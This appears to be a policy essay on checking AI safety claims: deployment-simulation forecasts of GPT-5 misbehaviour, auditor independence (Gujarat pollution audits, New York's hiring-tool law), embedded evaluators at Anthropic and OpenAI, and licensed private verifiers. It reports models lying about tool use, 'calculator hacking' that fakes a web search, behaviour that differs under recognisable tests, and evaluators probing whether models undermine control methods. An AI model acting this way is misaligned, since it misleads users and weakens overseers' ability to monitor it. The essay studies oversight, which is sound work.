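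Williams, Sheahan and colleagues developed this into a forecasting method at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to study four releases in the GPT-5 series. For each release, they estimated how often the new model would misbehave in 20 ways, such as lying about its use of tools or producing banned sexual content. They applied the same automated graders to real conversations after release and compared the rates.

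The method made tests harder to recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations, it labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests.

The method's forecasts varied in accuracy and were most useful for predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Among comparable problems whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave, were right in 7 of 13.

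For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates. They compared the forecasts with estimates from the usual tests, which covered only nine of the 20 problems, and with the assumption that the previous model's rates would stay the same.

| Problems compared | Simulation closer than the usual tests | Simulation closer than assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6 of 9 | 11 of 20 |
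| Rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| Rate changed by less | 2 of 5 | 3 of 9 |

Overall, the simulation did not beat the assumption that nothing would change, which was one of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. It did better on problems whose rates changed substantially, but this comparison favours the simulation because assuming no change is always wrong in those cases. Nobody knows before a release which problems those will be. Still, developers care most about sudden changes, which the assumption of no change can never predict.

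Across three releases, predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so even a crude forecast that ranked them correctly would have a high correlation.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix. However, the method would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in the period.

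Accuracy here also means agreement between two sets of automated grades. If the graders miss a subtle kind of deception in both the simulation and real use, the forecast will look accurate even though both figures are too low. OpenAI ran the study on its own models with its own data, so it was a first-party check. The data excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models.

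Outsiders can use a less accurate version of this method. The researchers repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. An independent tester could use the method to look for large differences between companies' models, but not to certify that a particular failure is rare.

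Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that change. Letting an unreleased agent repeat old tasks on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI instead had a language model imitate the responses of files and websites, and tried this on about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. Another model was given pairs of real and imitated sessions and asked to pick the real one. At first it chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, effectively guessing, after the imitator gained access to material such as the original code and past responses. The imitation was therefore realistic, but the result does not yet show that it can forecast how often agents misbehave.

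A simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a disastrous failure that happens once in 10 million. Governments' tests for dangerous abilities are still necessary for such cases because they can show that a model is able to cause serious harm, even if they can't show how often it will.

A hospital could use the same approach for its summariser. Before accepting a new version, it could run it on last month's records, have doctors count the errors, and publish the error rate it expected in use. Three months later, it could compare that figure with the error rate in a sample of the summaries doctors had used. Before winter, the hospital can only validate the claim that the tool will be safe that season, but in spring it can verify a numerical forecast. A tester who published many such forecasts would also build a record that buyers could check.

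### Do certified systems cause fewer incidents?

None of these studies followed certified or government-tested systems to see whether they caused fewer incidents than similar systems without such checks. Singapore's pilot published no incident rates either. To justify paying for certification, a hospital needs to know whether a certificate predicts fewer incidents and whether the testing itself prevents incidents. Careful developers may be more likely to seek certificates, so certified tools could be safer even if the certification process did not improve them.

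To find out whether certificates predict safety, researchers would have to register tools before testing and keep the failed ones in the study. Hospitals would normally reject a failed tool, but they could run it in the background while doctors worked from the full notes. For a year, reviewers who didn't know the test results would count serious errors per 1,000 summaries, using the same definition of a serious error at every hospital. If tools that passed made serious errors about as often as tools that failed, the certificate would have little predictive value.

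Finding out whether testing prevents incidents would take a randomised trial. A programme with more applicants than it could test at once could draw lots to decide which tools to test first, then compare their incidents with those of the tools still waiting. This would be fair to the applicants, since some would have to wait anyway.

Such a trial would need many tools. Suppose 10% of untested tools cause a serious incident within a year and testing halves that to 5%. Researchers would need about 435 tools in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Singapore's programme had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026. Researchers could use fewer tools if they counted smaller errors instead, but they would also have to check that those errors go along with serious harm.

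There are too few frontier models for a trial of this size, and nobody would release a dangerous one to complete the comparison group. Researchers could instead compare forecasts with less serious events that come before a disaster, such as unauthorised access to outside systems. Developers would have to report these events in the same way and say how much each model was used, because a widely used model can cause more incidents than a less-used one even if it is safer per task.

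## Can an auditor be trusted when the audited company pays or controls access?

Even a test that predicts a system's behaviour well can mislead a hospital if the tester reports the result too favourably. Testers have a motive to do this when the company they check chooses them, pays them or decides what they may see. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in western India rather than from AI.

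### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a private auditor. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), tested a different arrangement for two years. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules, while another 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

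Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund, so plants could not reward or punish auditors for what they reported. Independent engineers also repeated a random fifth of the pollution readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings closely matched the engineers'.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the worst polluters making most of the cuts.

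Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups, and the same firms reported more truthfully under the new rules. This suggests that the old arrangement gave ordinary firms a reason to lie, and that Gujarat could not have solved the problem just by finding more honest ones.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. A regulator that copied only the central payment might get a much smaller improvement.

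### What carries over to AI?

An auditor who lies for a client keeps the client but risks exposure. Suppose the client's future business is worth $50,000 to the auditor, and exposure would cost the auditor $200,000. Lying is then profitable if the chance of exposure is below 25%. Random assignment and central payment remove most of the reward for lying, and back-checks raise the chance of exposure.

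Back-checks work especially well when an auditor takes many readings. If engineers recheck a random fifth of the readings, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one of them rechecked. Under the same rule, an auditor who makes a single judgement about one AI company has only a 20% chance of having it rechecked.

A health service could copy most of the Gujarat design to test tools like the hospital summariser. It could collect fees from developers, draw testers by lot, and have other doctors regrade a fifth of the summaries without seeing the first grades. The developer would have to keep a copy of the tested version, because a repeat test on an updated tool can't show whether the first tester was honest. Doctors disagree about which omissions are serious, so some mismatched grades would be innocent, but the health service would have reason to look more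 closely at a tester whose mismatches nearly always favoured the developer.

The schemes in Singapore and Europe mostly let the company choose its tester. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the developer of a biometric system that needs an outside assessment can generally choose its notified body.

Back-checks are harder to apply to the companies that build frontier models. An engineer can return to a chimney, measure its emissions again and compare them with the legal limit, but an audit of a frontier company may end in a judgement, such as that the risk of sabotage is low, based on confidential records and interviews. A second team would need the same access and could honestly reach a different conclusion. The Gujarat experiment also studied auditors who depended on their clients for money. It did not test unpaid auditors who depend on a company for access, though the two situations are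 similar enough to be a concern.

### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, was an early legal test of AI auditing. It applies to employers that use software to largely replace human judgement in scoring or screening candidates. They must obtain an independent bias audit no more than a year before using the software, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using it.

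The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor then uses these rates to calculate impact ratios, the measure Fairly AI used in Singapore's pilot. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, or whether the tool picks people who do the job well. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

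The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but either of them can still pay for the audit.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit, but the rest had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs, since it applies only if the tool's output carries enough weight in the decision. Employers make that judgement themselves, and outsiders can't see how. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer complied with the law or violated it.

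The New York State Comptroller later examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years. When the Comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, but the auditors found at least 17 possible violations when they reviewed the same companies.

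Plants in Gujarat submitted audit reports, many of them false. In New York, investigators could rarely find a report at all, which mostly suggests that audits were not done, and neither study there shows whether the auditors who did the work were honest. Central payment and back-checks would do little about an employer that never orders an audit. The city would first need a clearer definition of the tools the law covers, perhaps a register of employers that use them, and an enforcement agency that looks for violations without waiting for complaints, because candidates seldom know what software rejected them.

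The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says the law appears too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. It also warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

### What would a full audit of a frontier developer involve?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published a proposal for frontier AI auditing that is meant to prevent both failures. They want auditors to examine the whole company for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of its models, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. The auditors would check the company's own claims and judge its practices against regulations and industry best practice.

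The table shows what each of their four assurance levels involves.

| Level | What the auditor does | Recommendation in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examines particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | Starting point for all frontier AI |
| 2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
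| 3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers the full range of systems, processes and risks | Research and early trials |
| 4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Research and early trials |

An auditor may need access to a model's internals, its training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, minutes of safety decisions, and staff. A higher level of assurance requires more of this access. To protect secrets, the company could show the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share directly. The auditor would then have to trust the summary, which would be a problem if the audited company's own model wrote it.

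Recent assessments give a rough idea of how much work an audit takes. The non-profit evaluator METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks to study one question at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 1,100 hours at 40 hours a week, while many of the pairs in Singapore's pilot spent 50 to 100 hours on an application. A level-two audit of all four kinds of risk would presumably take several times as long. The company's staff would also have to find documents, explain them and prepare secure access.

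Several of the proposal's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate frontier models and could expect more work if companies adopted the proposal. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for support from people who would not do the audits.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

For years, most outside evaluators of frontier models saw a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some dangers. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face happened during development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo Research wants evaluators to work inside companies with employee-level access.

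In September 2026 Anthropic committed to such an arrangement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at his company too. Both companies also signed that month's White House accord, which calls for an external auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, which is the main news in Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions.

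A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each has a narrower task. Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's methods for controlling them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run.

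The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and records of earlier runs |
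| Possible redactions | Limited kinds of sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Its conclusions, and whether redactions affected them | Two reports, and an explanation of how redactions limit them | A report on released models only, and whether restrictions affected it |

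The terms for interviewing employees may matter as much as access to models. Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Apollo Research also can't publish something it learned only from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

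Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If the logs show the gap, the assessors can report it. If there are no logs and OpenAI won't confirm the engineer's account, the assessors can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits their conclusions, but not reveal what the engineer told them. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives an employee with a serious concern less reason to risk talking.

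Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. She also said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise, and the published terms support that conclusion.

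The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because Apollo Research's case for embedding rests largely on the dangers models pose before release. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than OpenAI's managers will know what the public report omits. Transluce can also take disputes about access directly to that committee.

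Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy than to an audit. Its researchers will study the inside of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's staff make them safer, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An assessor that might later sell itself to the company it assesses has a conflict of interest even if it charges nothing.

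### What did METR learn at Anthropic?

With its inside view of Anthropic, METR has already revealed something outsiders could not have known. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI would speed up AI research faster than people could manage. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

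METR also read the private version, which was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but the company also wrote that the overall figure could plausibly exceed 2. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Because 1.97 is below 2, the public statement could be literally true and still give readers the wrong impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions.

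The number 2 mattered because Anthropic's own safety policy sets a threshold for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low. But it concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration, and that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

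METR published its own estimates on the same day, 5 November. The figures below, as Bot Mutiny reports them, compare the recent rate of improvement with the earlier one.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
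| Other reasonable ways to analyse the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 |

METR guessed, again with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. These ranges support the criticism that Anthropic's public wording made the answer sound more settled than its private evidence suggested, but they do not establish that the true figure was above 2 in August or even in November.

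On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. METR's review had come out five days earlier, but the timing alone doesn't show that the review caused the announcement. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic had already written that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.

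In a May review, METR (2026) also judged that Anthropic's earlier report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey that provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published either criticism.

This record is evidence that METR is honest, but it doesn't show whether METR could catch a company that tried to deceive it. Anthropic itself handed over the private report. For a 2025 review, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and held interviews. Documents that staff wrote before anyone planned an audit are the most useful of these because they weren't written to satisfy an auditor, but the company still chose which to share. Catching a company that tried to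 deceive its auditor would take an audit at the fourth assurance level, which does not exist yet.

### What can readers still not check?

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

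Readers therefore know how much is missing but can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly. This matters because METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them. Sceptics can't measure again, as the engineers in Gujarat could, so they can only decide whether to trust METR.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to try to find out what had been redacted. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the full report or the missing information. White broadly accepted METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

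A company has good reason not to publish methods that would speed up AI research, especially if it believes the field is moving too fast. But Anthropic could still show the material to another independent expert under the same confidentiality terms as METR's, and that expert could publish a one-page statement on whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

The terms of each engagement also affect how much a reader can infer from the absence of critical reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered another part of the August report for METR, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But if a company with a veto blocks the most critical of four reviews, the three it allows can all be accurate and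 still, taken together, make the company look too good. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four companies, the companies also approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

In the blog post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such ties might have to withdraw. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

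Gyges wrote this in September, before METR's two November reports. The criticism in those reports weakens the claim that METR can't be independent, but the objection about authority still stands. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside a bank. But a bank can't remove its examiners after a bad report, and their regulator can order changes. METR can publish a warning, but Anthropic decides how to respond.

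### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Auditors may find it easier to stop depending on companies for money than for access. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it received free use of Anthropic's models, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and workspace. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it does not need fees from the companies it assesses. Donations can also create conflicts of interest if the donors have a stake in an AI company. And they leave the company in control of access, so even a well-funded evaluator can lose the workspace and login it needs to do its work if the company ends the agreement.

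Disclosing conflicts of interest is easy and lets readers decide how much to trust an audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose all financial relationships, and want a waiting period before anyone moves between an AI company and one of its auditors. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Brundage and colleagues also propose standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot choose the auditor who asks for the least access. However, disclosure does not remove a conflict. In Gujarat, everyone knew that the plants paid the auditors, and the auditors still reported false readings.

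In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes a system much closer to the Gujarat experiment. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors, assign one to each audit, and fund the audits with fees from AI companies that opt in. Developers would still pay, but they could not choose their auditors or offer them future audits.

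American financial auditing shows why it matters who assigns the auditor. After accounting scandals such as Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect and discipline auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. But public companies still choose and pay their own financial auditors, so the board deals with poor audits but doesn't remove the main incentive for them. The clearinghouse would address that incentive directly.

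Companies can choose whether to join the clearinghouse, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay out. Employers in New York could in effect do the same by deciding that the law did not cover their tools. Voluntary membership would work only if customers, insurers or government buyers were suspicious of companies that stayed out. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring audits in public procurement, which would let a hospital system or a defence ministry apply that pressure. Proposals to license private verifiers, which some US lawmakers and companies favour, also have to settle who picks the verifier.

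The think tank chose an intermediary partly because it expects recent Supreme Court decisions to weaken the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But its clearinghouse would also answer to the government. A body that assigns auditors could send friendly ones to a favoured company, so it should choose auditors at random from a public list of qualified firms and publish each selection.

### Cost, secrecy and scarce expertise

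Assigning auditors by lot takes more time when the work is complicated. A newly assigned pollution auditor can measure an unfamiliar chimney, but a new team at a frontier developer has to learn the company's computer systems, its internal tests and which employees know what. If the company got a different auditor every year, each team might spend much of its time learning these things. A clearinghouse could instead assign a team for, say, three years with no renewal. The team would have time to learn, and it couldn't win a renewal by going easy on the company.

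Each additional auditor is another place from which secrets can leak. METR disclosed two security incidents this year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Working on site with company equipment, as at Anthropic and OpenAI, reduces the risk but lets the company see what its auditors look at.

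The shortage of experts may be the hardest obstacle. Testing whether a model hides its intentions takes skills that AI companies also want and can pay more for than auditors can. METR already assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect what the public believes about two leading developers at once. If only three or four organisations are qualified, choosing the auditor by lot would do little to reduce a company's influence, especially if all of them hope to work with the company on research. Lowering the accreditation standard would increase the number of qualified auditors, but it would let in some that a company could easily mislead.

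An auditor with more access still needs skill and method. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed expertise and repeatable tests alongside access when discussing Anthropic's arrangement.

Repeatable tests would also allow a limited version of Gujarat's back-checks. The company could keep a sealed copy of the model and records that the first team used, and a second team, chosen by someone else, could repeat a random tenth of the analyses. For an assessment the size of METR's, that would take about 110 hours, plus the time to learn the systems. The second team could check whether the first had counted correctly, left out bad results or favoured the company wherever the evidence was unclear, but it could not remeasure an overall judgement about risk.

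## Can verification replace binding rules?

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would change who picks an auditor. A more ambitious American idea is for the government to license private organisations to check AI developers. Those organisations would also work out the technical standards that a regulator would otherwise have to write. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law & AI republished, credits the idea to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who calls it "regulatory markets". Dean Ball, who worked on technology policy at the White House, argued for a version called "private governance", and the non-profit Fathom turned it into model legislation.

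Fathom campaigns for such laws, so its descriptions of the model are also arguments for it. Philanthropists fund Fathom, which takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers.

### The case for checking results

A detailed rule can be out of date before it takes effect. The EU postponed its main duties for high-risk AI partly because the technical standards weren't ready. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the SAFE AI Act as the strongest current US proposal, but most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to take effect.

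Officials also understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them. Supporters of private verification expect specialist firms to follow the technology more closely than a government agency can, and they expect competition to keep the firms' methods current.

Rules that require a particular method can also make it harder to switch to a better one. Suppose a law required a second doctor to check every AI-written summary of a hospital patient's notes. Hospitals would have to keep paying for that even if someone invented a cheaper check that caught more errors. A rule about outcomes could instead limit the tool to omitting a serious allergy from at most one summary in 10,000, and leave the method to the developer. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* criticises "command-and-control" regulation for tending to focus on whether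 companies follow procedures rather than on outcomes.

The argument for replacing binding rules with verification is strongest when a tester can measure the outcome. Checking the allergy limit would take about 30,000 summaries without a failure, which is expensive but possible. Nobody can run a similar test for the chance that a model will help cause a pandemic.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. It adds that people disagree about which risks matter most and how they might arise. Speakers at Fathom's February 2026 workshop said that typical evaluations use a handful of prompts, while real failures can emerge after hundreds of turns of conversation.

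The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the most important requirements in OpenAI's plan for a federal framework, including outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. A law requiring audits could create demand for better methods, but the first audits would have to use the current ones.

### How independent verification would work

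An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is a private body that the government licenses to check AI developers against set outcomes. The usual version of the model has seven steps:

1. The government sets the outcomes, such as an acceptable level of risk.
2. A private organisation applies for a licence and explains how it would test for those outcomes.
3. The government grants the licence if the applicant is independent and its methods are good enough.
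4. Licensed organisations compete for developers' business.
5. A developer hires one of them, which examines the AI system and certifies it if it achieves the outcomes.
6. The certified developer gets a benefit, such as legal protection, easier access to insurance or a mark that customers trust.
7. The government monitors the verifiers and withdraws the licence of any that do the job badly.

Laws in California, New York and Illinois already require developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by a member of Fathom, objects that these laws leave developers "grading their own homework". An independent verification organization (IVO) would examine the product itself, much as an independent laboratory crash-tests a car.

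The model therefore still needs a binding rule. It replaces many rules about how developers should work with one about what they must achieve, so it depends heavily on how clearly lawmakers write that rule.

Under the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from the US House of Representatives, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $20 billion and a disaster would cost $10 trillion. A verifier who puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 calculates an expected loss of $1 billion and passes the model. A second verifier who puts the chance at 1 in 100 calculates an expected loss of $100 billion and fails it. Both have applied the standard correctly, and no existing test could show which is right.

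The director of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would license the verifiers and could require them all to estimate risk in the same way. But the government would then need much of the expertise that the verification model was supposed to make unnecessary. Supporters can reply that judging a few verifiers' plans takes less knowledge than writing rules for a whole industry, and the draft would let the director consult panels of experts.

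### Developers who hire their own referees

AI Frontiers' main objection is that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. The pollution auditors in Gujarat worked under a similar arrangement and reported many illegal readings as legal.

Letting developers choose their verifier can distort the results even if every verifier is honest. Suppose a state licenses five verifiers, and each independently has an 80% chance of failing a certain dangerous model. If the state picks the verifier at random, the model has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer picks, and can find out beforehand how each verifier would judge the model, the developer has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding at least one that would pass it.

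Fathom expects competition to drive "a race to the top" in testing. Whether it does depends on who the verifiers' customers are. Hospitals and insurers would prefer the verifier that catches the most faults, but a developer in a hurry to release a model might prefer one that catches fewer.

Under the draft Great American AI Act, a verifier would have to disclose its funding and show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophe. The director could also order a second audit to check the first one's findings, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. However, the draft requires the developer to obtain that audit, so the developer could choose the second auditor too unless the regulations prevented it.

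The draft also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they audited. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, because one missed danger could lead to a claim for billions of dollars. But this much protection leaves a careless verifier facing little penalty beyond the loss of its licence.

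Fathom would address the conflict of interest by separating the developer, the tester and the body that sets the standard. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticises OpenAI's plan because developers would hire their own auditors rather than use government-licensed evaluators with rules on conflicts of interest. Under the draft Great American AI Act, which Fathom praises, developers would also hire their own verifiers, but only licensed ones. Fathom accepts that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory verification.

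AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risks would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to look for problems.

But insurers would need verification too. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers can't see which models their customers run, how they govern them or whether their claimed safety controls exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed the checks they needed to make their customers safer rather than just charge them for the risk. Insurance also gives a weaker incentive to prevent the largest disasters, because an insurer with $20 billion of capital can lose only $20 billion, even if the damage comes to $2 trillion.

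Testing and insurance could work together if the insurer chose and paid the tester. The tester would then be working for a client that wanted to know about problems before it sold the policy.

### Should a certificate protect a company in court?

A voluntary scheme has to give developers a reason to take part. Fathom proposes a "rebuttable presumption" that a certified developer met a heightened standard of care, according to Digital Watch Observatory's conference summary, *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*. A court would assume that the developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise.

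Ball's version would protect developers from lawsuits over their users' misuse of a system. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have shielded developers from tort liability (lawsuits over harm) if they met a private organisation's standards. The bill failed this session. Connecticut went further than any other state, enacting a pilot this spring. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court without shielding it completely. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

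Benefits like these could create the kind of scheme the Center for Democracy and Technology warned about, one that protects companies more than the public. Suppose a certified summariser omits an allergy and the patient dies. A family suing for negligence already has to show that the developer was careless. If the law presumed that the developer had taken care, the family would probably also have to find fault with the audit, which could require expensive experts and access to confidential records.

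A presumption is weaker than immunity, and developers may not volunteer for strict tests without a reward, but the reward should depend on what the test can show. If one certified tool in seven is unsafe, the presumption would protect the makers of unsafe tools as well as the makers of safe ones. Lawmakers could limit the damage by applying the presumption only to failures that the verifier tested for. A developer whose tool was certified for rarely inventing facts would then get no protection in a case about something the tool left out.

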